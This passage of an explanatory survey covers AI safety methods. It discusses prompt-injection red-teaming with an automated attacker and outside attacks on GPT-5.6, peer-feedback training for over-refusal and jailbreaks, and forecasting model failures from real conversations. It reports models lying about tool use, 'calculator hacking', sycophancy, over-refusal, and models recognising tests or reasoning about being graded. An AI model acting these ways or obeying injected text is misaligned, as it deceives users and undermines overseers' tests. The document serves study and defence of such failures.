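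The low figure for new attacks is compatible with the much weaker results on held-out sets. The held-out attacks were included because they were strong or unfamiliar, and nearly half of those in the worst set still worked. The exercise that produced new attacks counted every attempt, including GPT-Red's early drafts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. If GPT-Red needed 50 drafts to find one attack that worked, the rate would be 2%.

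For this reason, the "under 4%" for GPT-5.6 isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 32% of the time. Successes probably cluster in the easier scenarios, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red can break could be much lower than 32%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* also notes that a small success rate adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

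### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red?

OpenAI measured its own models, and GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks during the test, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But it had finished learning before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, so it could not learn from the new model. In Go, a defender could beat every attacker it had trained against and still lose to a new one. Dziemian and colleagues cite work showing that adaptive attackers can easily break defences with a reported 0% attack success rate on fixed tests.

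Interpreting the jump from 5.2% to 95.9% requires particular care because an early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, so OpenAI could train against it. The result shows that OpenAI can largely fix a weakness once GPT-Red has found it, but not how many other weaknesses remain.

GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red. It is a newer and more capable model, and it had other safety training. To isolate GPT-Red's contribution, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, whereas its published results compare one release with another. The share of known attacks that each release resisted gives some idea of the timing:

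| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement on connected services, such as email and calendars, had come by GPT-5.2. OpenAI used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red before GPT-5.6, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. If the announcement is right, something else produced the largest gain in the table. The improvement on search and function calls came later and fits better with the growing use of automated attackers, though it could have other causes.

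GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks, which are a useful check because GPT-Red was not involved in writing them. But the test is easier than it may seem, because people had succeeded in only 13% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left limited room to improve, and they wrote their attacks for 2025 models. The organisers also gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models to help with later training, although OpenAI describes this set as held out.

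Results on coding agents, the held-out area, are stronger evidence. GPT-5.6 had seen no prompt injections in that area, yet it became more robust to them there during training. It must have learned something more general than how to recognise particular attacks in particular places. But GPT-Red had trained on coding tasks, so the results test GPT-5.6 in a new setting more than against a new attacker.

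Together with the controlled experiment on IH-Challenge, this makes it likely that training against a learning attacker helped, but how much it contributed to GPT-5.6 is unknown.

### Over-refusal and untested areas

OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and that the model's normal abilities were unaffected, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives over-refusal figures. The reward for finishing the original task makes widespread refusal less likely, but subtler problems are still possible, such as an agent ignoring a legitimate instruction in a document because it looks like an attack.

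In the published results of the earlier experiment with GPT-5-Mini, the model's score rose from 79% to 100% on over-refusal tests similar to the training tasks and went from 91% to 90% on a separate test. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed. But its win rate in ordinary conversation against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A model can avoid over-refusal and still become somewhat less pleasant to use, which a test of refusals alone would not detect.

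OpenAI says GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks. This is consistent with the system card, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test of jailbreaks over several turns. OpenAI calls these results provisional, but they suggest that the large gains against prompt injection did not extend to jailbreaks. GPT-Red also controls only a single message or a small set of files in each task, while a real attacker might plant text in several places that an agent will read.

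### Outside tests

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, and outside researchers have since tested the cheaper models. *Divide and Inject* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna on indirect injections. The average attack success rate fell from 66.7% to 37.0% in email tasks, from 44.4% to 7.4% in tasks on the code-hosting site GitHub, and from 37.0% to zero in the messaging program Slack. These percentages are imprecise, since they could come from as few as 27 tests per setting, but they support OpenAI's claim of a real improvement. They also show that a model's apparent robustness depends heavily on where the attack arrives.

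A study from September 2026 is less reassuring. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker with only four billion parameters. When such an attacker faces GPT-5.6 from the start, every attempt fails, so they used a curriculum of increasingly robust target models, each of which the attacker could already beat occasionally. They then tested it on two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDyn and AgentDojo:

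| Target | Tasks | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | AgentDyn | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | AgentDojo | 41.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | AgentDyn | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | AgentDojo | 10.4% | 29.9% |

On AgentDyn, attackers trained without the curriculum never succeeded against Luna or Terra. On AgentDojo, a standard fixed attack and the same small model without any training also never succeeded against either. A developer who had run only those tests would have concluded that both models were completely robust.

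The study used different tasks from OpenAI's and a medium reasoning setting, so one can't attribute the whole gap between these rates and OpenAI's 3% to the attacker. Its attacker had also practised on about a third of the AgentDyn cases, though on none from AgentDojo. Probably the most important difference is that GPT-Red finished learning before GPT-5.6 was trained, whereas Yin and colleagues' attacker learned from the finished models. The two tests also rank the models differently, as Luna had the lowest attack success rate in OpenAI's exercise but was by far the easier target here.

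Real attackers also come after release, so the later test is more relevant to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. Training an attacker this way would take them many queries, and a company that watches for suspicious use might notice and block them. But they could train it on a different system from the one they meant to attack. Without further training, the attacker trained on Terra succeeded against the newer GPT-6 Luna in 47.3% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts.

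## Agents that correct instead of attack: WaltzRL, Stable Alignment and A3

A refund agent that trains against an attacker gets feedback on whether it was fooled, but not on what it should have done. Another AI system can explain this or write practice cases about the mistake. WaltzRL, which researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University released in October 2025 and revised in April 2026, has one model correct another's answers. Stable Alignment, an older system, collected corrections from a simulated society of 100 agents. Anthropic's A3, from March 2026, writes a set of practice cases about a single observed failure.

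### One exchange in WaltzRL

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The conversation agent answers the user. The feedback agent then compares the answer with a list of safety guidelines and writes its reasoning, two labels for whether the answer is unsafe and whether it is an over-refusal, and advice. If neither label is positive, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise the conversation agent reads the advice, but not the reasoning or the labels, and writes a new answer. The experiments allow only one revision, to save computing power.

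In one published example, a user asks for "legitimate methods to disguise the source of income". This sounds like money laundering, and the conversation agent refuses. The feedback agent labels the refusal safe but unnecessary. It advises the conversation agent to discuss tax avoidance and financial planning in general terms, perhaps mentioning blind trusts and offshore accounts, without helping anyone evade tax. The second answer explains both and recommends a tax professional.

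The advice here contains an outline of the answer. In other cases the feedback agent drafted whole sentences for the conversation agent to use, although its instructions don't ask for this. The instructions say the feedback agent need not comment on quality, so a revision can be safe but wrong. In another example, the conversation agent replaced password-cracking code with a history of the technique, including a 2009 attack by hackers known as "forum member", which looks invented.

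### Rewarding feedback for its effect

WildGuard, the judge model that Self-RedTeam also used, decides whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is both safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 for anything else. The feedback agent's reward has three parts:

reward = 0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.10 × format

The improvement is the conversation agent's reward after the revision minus its reward before. The label term is 1 if both labels match the judge's and 0 otherwise. The format term is 1 if a program can read the output. In the income example, the conversation agent's reward rises from 0 to 1 and the labels are right, so the feedback agent earns the full 1.00.

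Training has two stages, with 10,000 prompts each, half of them jailbreaks and half harmless requests that models tend to refuse. In stage 1, the conversation agent stays frozen while the feedback agent learns the format and the labels. In stage 2, both learn together. By then most first answers are good, so the feedback agent could collect the 0.25 by approving everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove that term. With the format always correct, the formula gives these rewards:

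| First answer | What the feedback agent does | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Labels it correctly, and the revision is good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Labels it correctly, but the revision is still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Approves it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Approves it | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Wrongly asks for a revision | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In stage 2, the feedback agent gets the same reward whether it leaves a good answer alone or asks for a revision. It isn't penalized even if the revision spoils the answer. The improvement is then −1, but this is multiplied by zero because the agent must have mislabeled the good answer to trigger the revision. The habit of leaving good answers alone therefore has to carry over from stage 1.

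The trained agents rarely revised answers to ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Two untrained copies of Llama following the same procedure revised 42.6% of the answers, which lowered their win rate from 37.2% to 32.2%. The trained pair revised only 6.7%, and the win rate hardly changed (35.9% without feedback, 35.3% with it).

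The label term still matters in stage 2. In a separate test with a frozen conversation agent, removing it entirely from the formula left the feedback useful but reduced the accuracy of the labels, which determine when to intervene.

The conversation agent needs its own incentive to get the first answer right, because its partner gets the most reward when that answer is bad. It therefore trains on a random mix of first answers and revisions. Training it only on revisions raised the average attack success rate from 3.7% to 5.8%.

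### Fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals

Zhang and colleagues compared WaltzRL with several alternatives. One adds a filter, Llama Guard 4, that replaces anything it considers unsafe with a refusal. Another trains the conversation agent alone, with the same reward. A third gives an untrained conversation agent a fixed sentence of advice, chosen with the judge's own labels, so that the diagnosis is always right by the judge's standard. OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that models often refuse. The averages cover three sets of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones:

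| System | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, average | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Untrained Llama with filter | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| The same with filter | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Two agents, no training | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
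| Fixed advice from correct labels | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The filter made the model safer but increased over-refusal, as expected from a tool that can only block. WaltzRL had the best average on both measures. Reinforcement learning on a single model had already removed most of the over-refusal, and the feedback agent reduced average over-refusal by only one more point. The agent mainly improved safety, lowering the average attack success rate from 12.2% to 3.7%.

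Stage 2 was essential. After stage 1 alone, attacks succeeded on 11.7% of WildJailbreak prompts, and the pair refused 35.1% of the harmless OR-Bench requests, nearly twice the rate of two untrained agents. Untrained Llama refuses about 45% of these requests, and the stage 1 feedback agent intervened on only 30%, so many refusals went uncorrected.

The conversation agent's general ability barely changed. Its MMLU score went from 68.0% to 68.1%, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went from 34.8% to 33.8%.

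The training prompts came from the same collections as WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, so FORTRESS, a separately sourced benchmark, is a better test of whether the gains carry over. Attack success on FORTRESS fell from 40.4% to 6.2%. Over-refusal fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%, but it was already low.

More seriously, WildGuard supplied both the training reward and the test scores. Self-RedTeam had the same arrangement, and its apparent gain on one set of jailbreaks disappeared when another team used a different judge. The WaltzRL results do not include a check with a different judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both agents to succeed, but all the attacks were fixed in advance, so they did not test an attacker that adapts to the pair.

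### The cost of a second opinion

The feedback agent has to check every answer, even when it recommends no change, so the two agents write about 2.07 pieces of text per ordinary request, counting the answer, the check and the occasional revision. On WildJailbreak, where they revise 48.2% of answers, they write about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues consider the added delay similar to that of a filter, which developers already accept. But the feedback agent writes out its reasoning, while a filter's verdict can be a single word.

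A developer may not be able to avoid this cost by removing the feedback agent after training. At the end of stage 2, revised answers still earned noticeably more reward than first answers, and the safety results are for both agents together. The shop would have to pay for a permanent reviewer as well as a better-trained refund agent.

### A society of 100 agents

Stable Alignment used peer agents only to produce training data. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. They ran three of these simulated societies, one with GPT-4 and two with older OpenAI models.

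Each round starts with a sensitive question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. An agent drafts an answer, guided by its past answers to similar questions. Some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings. The agent then revises its answer and stores the new version in memory. ChatGPT, as an observer, rates the answer before and after the revision. The simulation ends when the ratings stop improving.

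Liu, Yang and colleagues recorded the drafts, ratings, explanations and revisions, and turned them into 169,000 training examples for Alpaca, a small model that had taken no part in the discussions. Alpaca learned from them in three stages:

- **Imitation.** It sees several answers to the same question and learns to prefer the one with the highest rating.
- **Self-critic.** It sees a question and an answer, and learns to write the kind of feedback that the peers gave.
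- **Realignment.** It sees a request that already contains a bad answer, and learns to write both the feedback and a better answer.

The imitation and realignment stages use the size of the rating gap as well as its direction. Let L be the training loss for an answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely, and let r be its rating. Then

total loss = L(best) + 0.2 × sum over the other answers of max(L(best) − L(other) + (r(best) − r(other)) × M, 0)

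where M is a constant. If the best answer has a rating of 7, the loss of an answer rated 6 must exceed the best answer's loss by M before its penalty disappears. For an answer rated 2, the gap must be 5M. Standard DPO, by contrast, only records which of two answers is better.

Human raters scored the resulting models from 1 to 10:

| Model | Ordinary requests | Requests with a bad answer attached |
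|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| After imitation | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| After self-critic training | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| After realignment | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 7.72 | 8.43 |

The second column uses the same format as the realignment exercises, so the high final score shows resistance to an attack the model had practised against. It is weaker evidence that the model would resist other jailbreaks.

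To see what the society added, Liu, Yang and colleagues also trained Alpaca on data from a simulation with a single agent. This model scored 7.22 on ordinary requests, compared with 7.35 for the one trained on the full society. So about 93% of the improvement over Alpaca came without peers, probably because even one agent was a much stronger model than the learner. The peers mattered more on prompts that tend to produce toxic text, where Alpaca scored 10.6, the single-agent version 11.5 and the society version 13.7 (higher is better). The single agent also had no feedback for revising its answers, so the comparison can't show whether 100 peers are better than two.

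WaltzRL keeps Stable Alignment's sequence of draft, comment and revision but needs only one peer, a feedback agent. The learner gets comments on its own current answers instead of studying other models' recorded discussions, and the feedback agent keeps learning too. WaltzRL also measures over-refusal directly. A3 prepares its training examples in advance, as Stable Alignment does, but chooses them based on where the learner fails.

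### A3: a course built from one mistake

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automate the work that usually follows the discovery of a failure. A3 starts with one example of bad behaviour, for instance from an automated audit, and takes four steps:

1. It describes the failure and forms a hypothesis about what kind of request causes it.
2. It writes new hypotheses, each differing from an earlier one in at most two ways, and takes into account how often the earlier ones caused a failure. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that look similar.
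3. It assigns about 70% of the material to training, 20% to validation and 10% to a final test. The final test contains only hypotheses that are absent from training and clearly different from it.
4. It fine-tunes the target model repeatedly. After each attempt it adjusts the settings, the weight of each hypothesis and the amount of ordinary training data in the mix.

Suppose the refund agent once gave money to someone posing as a regional manager. A3 might write cases with fake lawyers, then fake lawyers who spread their claim over several messages, along with honest customers who mention a lawyer. It could save cases with forged emails from head office for the final test.

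The developers wanted a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few false alarms on harmless requests as possible. They tested A3 on three problems in Qwen-2.5-7B: political bias, jailbreaks that combine several tricks, and sycophancy, which here meant abandoning a correct answer when the user disputed it. Ten rounds per problem, with five or six hypotheses each, produced roughly 1,000 to 1,200 harmful requests.

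On the final sycophancy test, the fine-tuned model failed 5.3% of the time, narrowly missing the target, and had false alarms on 1.1% of harmless requests. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of sycophancy. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason for caution when the same system writes both the training data and the test, even if it reserves unfamiliar cases for the test. The model's score on an external test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and its general ability stayed about the same.

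Adapting the lessons seems to help. For the combined jailbreaks, Zhang, Sleight and Benton tried a simpler method that generated ten times as many requests as needed and trained the model on the 10% that caused the worst responses. The model still failed 12.7% of the final test.

A3 did much less for Llama-3.1-8B, whose failure rate fell by just over two percentage points. Llama easily lost its general abilities during fine-tuning. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped from 46% to 12%. To protect those abilities, A3 used ordinary data for 85% of the training mix. Zhang, Sleight and Benton suggest adding safety examples during a model's main training instead of afterwards.

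*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, took on a similar task at a larger scale. AI agents developed training methods for ten kinds of failure, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same benchmarks, and did worse. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the humans closed 20%. The agents could test and refine their methods repeatedly, while the humans had to propose theirs in one go, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents had better initial ideas.

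### Useful explanations and shared blind spots

The main argument for peers is that an explanation contains more information than a win or a loss. WaltzRL's baselines give direct evidence of this. On OR-Bench, advice in the untrained feedback agent's own words reduced over-refusal to 18.3%, compared with 28.2% for a fixed sentence. The fixed sentence did worse even though its diagnosis was always correct and the feedback agent's labels were right only 63.9% of the time.

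The fixed sentence did better against harmful prompts, with an average attack success rate of 7.0% compared with 13.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it takes little explanation to get a model to decline a request, but that the model must be given a reason before it will answer one that looks risky.

The main argument against peers is that models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 wrong decisions and a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors, leaving 20. If 50 of the 100 come from a misreading of the policy that both models share, the reviewer catches none of those and 40 of the other 50, leaving 60.

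WaltzRL's design makes this plausible, since both agents start as the same Llama model, but its results don't measure it. The trained feedback agent's labels matched the judge's on 70.1% of WildJailbreak answers and 60.6% of OR-Bench answers, but the mismatches include false alarms as well as missed errors. A direct test would replace the feedback agent with one from a different model family, keep everything else the same, and compare which errors the two feedback agents miss.

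Peers might also learn to agree with each other instead of being right. WaltzRL limits this by rewarding both agents according to an outside judge, although they can still learn that judge's mistakes. Stable Alignment is more exposed to this problem because its agents revise their answers to get better ratings from their peers, and Liu, Yang and colleagues describe the stored answers as a group consensus. They also warn that such a society of agents may mostly reflect mainstream values. Their human evaluation is some reassurance, because people judged the trained model at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time on ordinary requests and 69% on adversarial ones.

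*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) takes the worry further, arguing that when AI agents do safety research that is hard to check, their work may contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor humans notice, and so create false confidence. The paper argues for this but does not measure it. Some experimental evidence shows that adding agents can make behaviour worse. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. However, those teams were working toward a shared goal, and their agents were not training one another.

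## Deployment Simulation: testing a model on real conversations before release

In the cases so far, developers or other models wrote the tasks, the attacks and the criticism. Developers would also like to know before release how a model handles real requests. To find out, OpenAI takes a conversation that someone had with an earlier model, deletes that model's reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these new replies can forecast how often a model will misbehave after release.

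Deployment Simulation validates a new model with past user data, not with feedback from people who have used it. The users in the conversations never see the new replies, so they can't respond by complaining, rephrasing or leaving. The shadow mode that Qi and colleagues recommend resembles release more closely because the agent works on live requests.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose the shop wants to replace its refund agent with a new model. It would take five steps:

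1. **Sample.** The shop picks customer messages at random from recent conversations with the old agent, such as "It came five weeks ago, but the zip broke on day two". It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. **Answer.** The new agent writes the next reply.
3. **Search.** Another model reads the new replies and looks for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
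4. **Forecast.** The shop adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each one and counts. If 12 of 100,000 replies promise a forbidden refund, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. **Check.** After release, the same grader counts the same failures in the new agent's real conversations.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

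Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. The first is that each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second is based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models fail, which are available for only nine of the categories. To turn a score on these prompts into a rate, they fitted a separate line for each category to the results of three earlier models. A line fitted to only three points gives an unreliable forecast, so beating it is a modest achievement.

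### What Williams and colleagues fixed in advance

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, the team publicly registered their forecasts, along with the categories, hypotheses, statistical tests and the period they would measure (days 7 to 21 after release). After the release they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts but nothing else in the plan. They registered the new forecasts on 20 April, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

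The main results therefore come from forecasts that were made without knowing the outcome but were not complete before release. A developer deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first version. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, and correcting them made the method look worse. One was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

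Williams and colleagues report the results for all three versions. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if neither forecast were really better:

| Version | Better than "no change" | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
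| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The preregistered test against "no change" did not support the method in any version. Its advantage over difficult prompts is more consistent, but Williams and colleagues caution against calling the final result confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes.

### Predicting the direction of a change

A developer may care less about a failure's exact rate than about whether it will become more common, and the method was better at predicting this. In 13 cases across three model changes, the real rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while testing with difficult prompts did so in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these results as 92% and 54%, percentages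 that don't show how few cases there were.

Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation made 9 of 10 correct predictions and difficult prompts made 7 of 10. The ties are still a weakness of a fixed test set, which can't show a change once every model passes it.

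The simulation's only error among the larger changes was serious. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. For the 14 smaller changes, predictions from the simulation were right 8 times and those from difficult prompts 9 times, so neither method did much better than chance.

### How close the rates came

Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, which means forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. A forecast of no change from the previous model also does well, because failures that were common with one model tend to stay common with the next. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median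 error is a factor of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the no-change forecast.

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
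| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly.

The preregistered test scored each forecast with a standard rule. If p is the forecast rate and K of N real replies contain the failure,

score = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score is better. The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures, so three categories largely decided the result. The good forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the poor one for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored slightly worse than "no change".

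Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than a "no change" forecast in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the other 9. The error of a "no change" forecast is the size of the change, so the categories that changed most are the ones where that forecast does worst. A developer can't know before release which categories these will be. The simulation is still useful, because a "no change" forecast can never predict a new problem.

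### An error by a factor of 21

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

Such an error can arise because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two parts:

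forecast / observed = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / observed)

The first part reflects the change in conversations, since the model and the simulation stay the same. The second reflects the simulation, since the conversations come from the same period as the observed rate. The parts can cancel if one pushes the forecast up and the other down.

Changes in the conversations caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. Most of the other large errors also came mainly from the simulation.

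Calculator hacking can only happen when the model uses its browser, so the forecast depends on how closely the simulated browser and the software around it match the product. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of mismatches was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and has since been fixed. Tools remain harder to reproduce, because a web search returns different pages a month later and a file may no longer exist.

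Changes in what users ask still affect failure rates. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Users' requests were not the only cause, because OpenAI also updated its models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the latest conversations, though their own forecasts used conversations from a longer period.

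### New failures and rare ones

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' automated search later found it in a simulation of that model. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Because it was fairly common and they already knew about it, this one success is weak evidence of how many subtler failures the search would miss.

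For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten would be 0.5%. A search of the real conversations found no new kind. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the search notices every kind of failure that occurs at least ten times.

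A simulation can't reveal a failure that never occurs in the sample. If each of n independent replies has probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which is where the rule of thumb in the refund example comes from. After 100,000 replies without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 100,000 replies | In 1 million replies |
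|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 33,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The actual limit may be worse than the one in the table, because conversations on the same subject are not fully independent and the grader may miss the few failures that occur.

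One remedy is to sample risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. If the shop includes refund complaints at 50 times their normal frequency, it counts each failure in those conversations as one fiftieth of a failure. This helps only if the shop knows where failures are likely. For deliberate attacks, a developer still needs adversarial tests such as those with GPT-Red.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

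Real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, they showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

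| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated conversations, the separate copy suspected a test 5.1% of the time, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The traditional tests were easy to spot because they used exam-style questions or requested a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

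This large difference removes one of the main doubts about tests before release. But GPT-5.2 was tested on conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.2. In an actual forecast, the new model would see earlier replies from a different model, which might be a clue that it is being tested. The second and third measures also miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter notes that models start to suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This also happens in real use, so a simulation without such surprises could produce less suspicion than real use does.

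### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, editing files and contacting other services. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings of each task side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of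 the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had all of them.

That shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell simulated endings from real ones. OpenAI later used the method for its next model and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real ending. It picked the simulated one 42% of the time. Failure rates are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real use.

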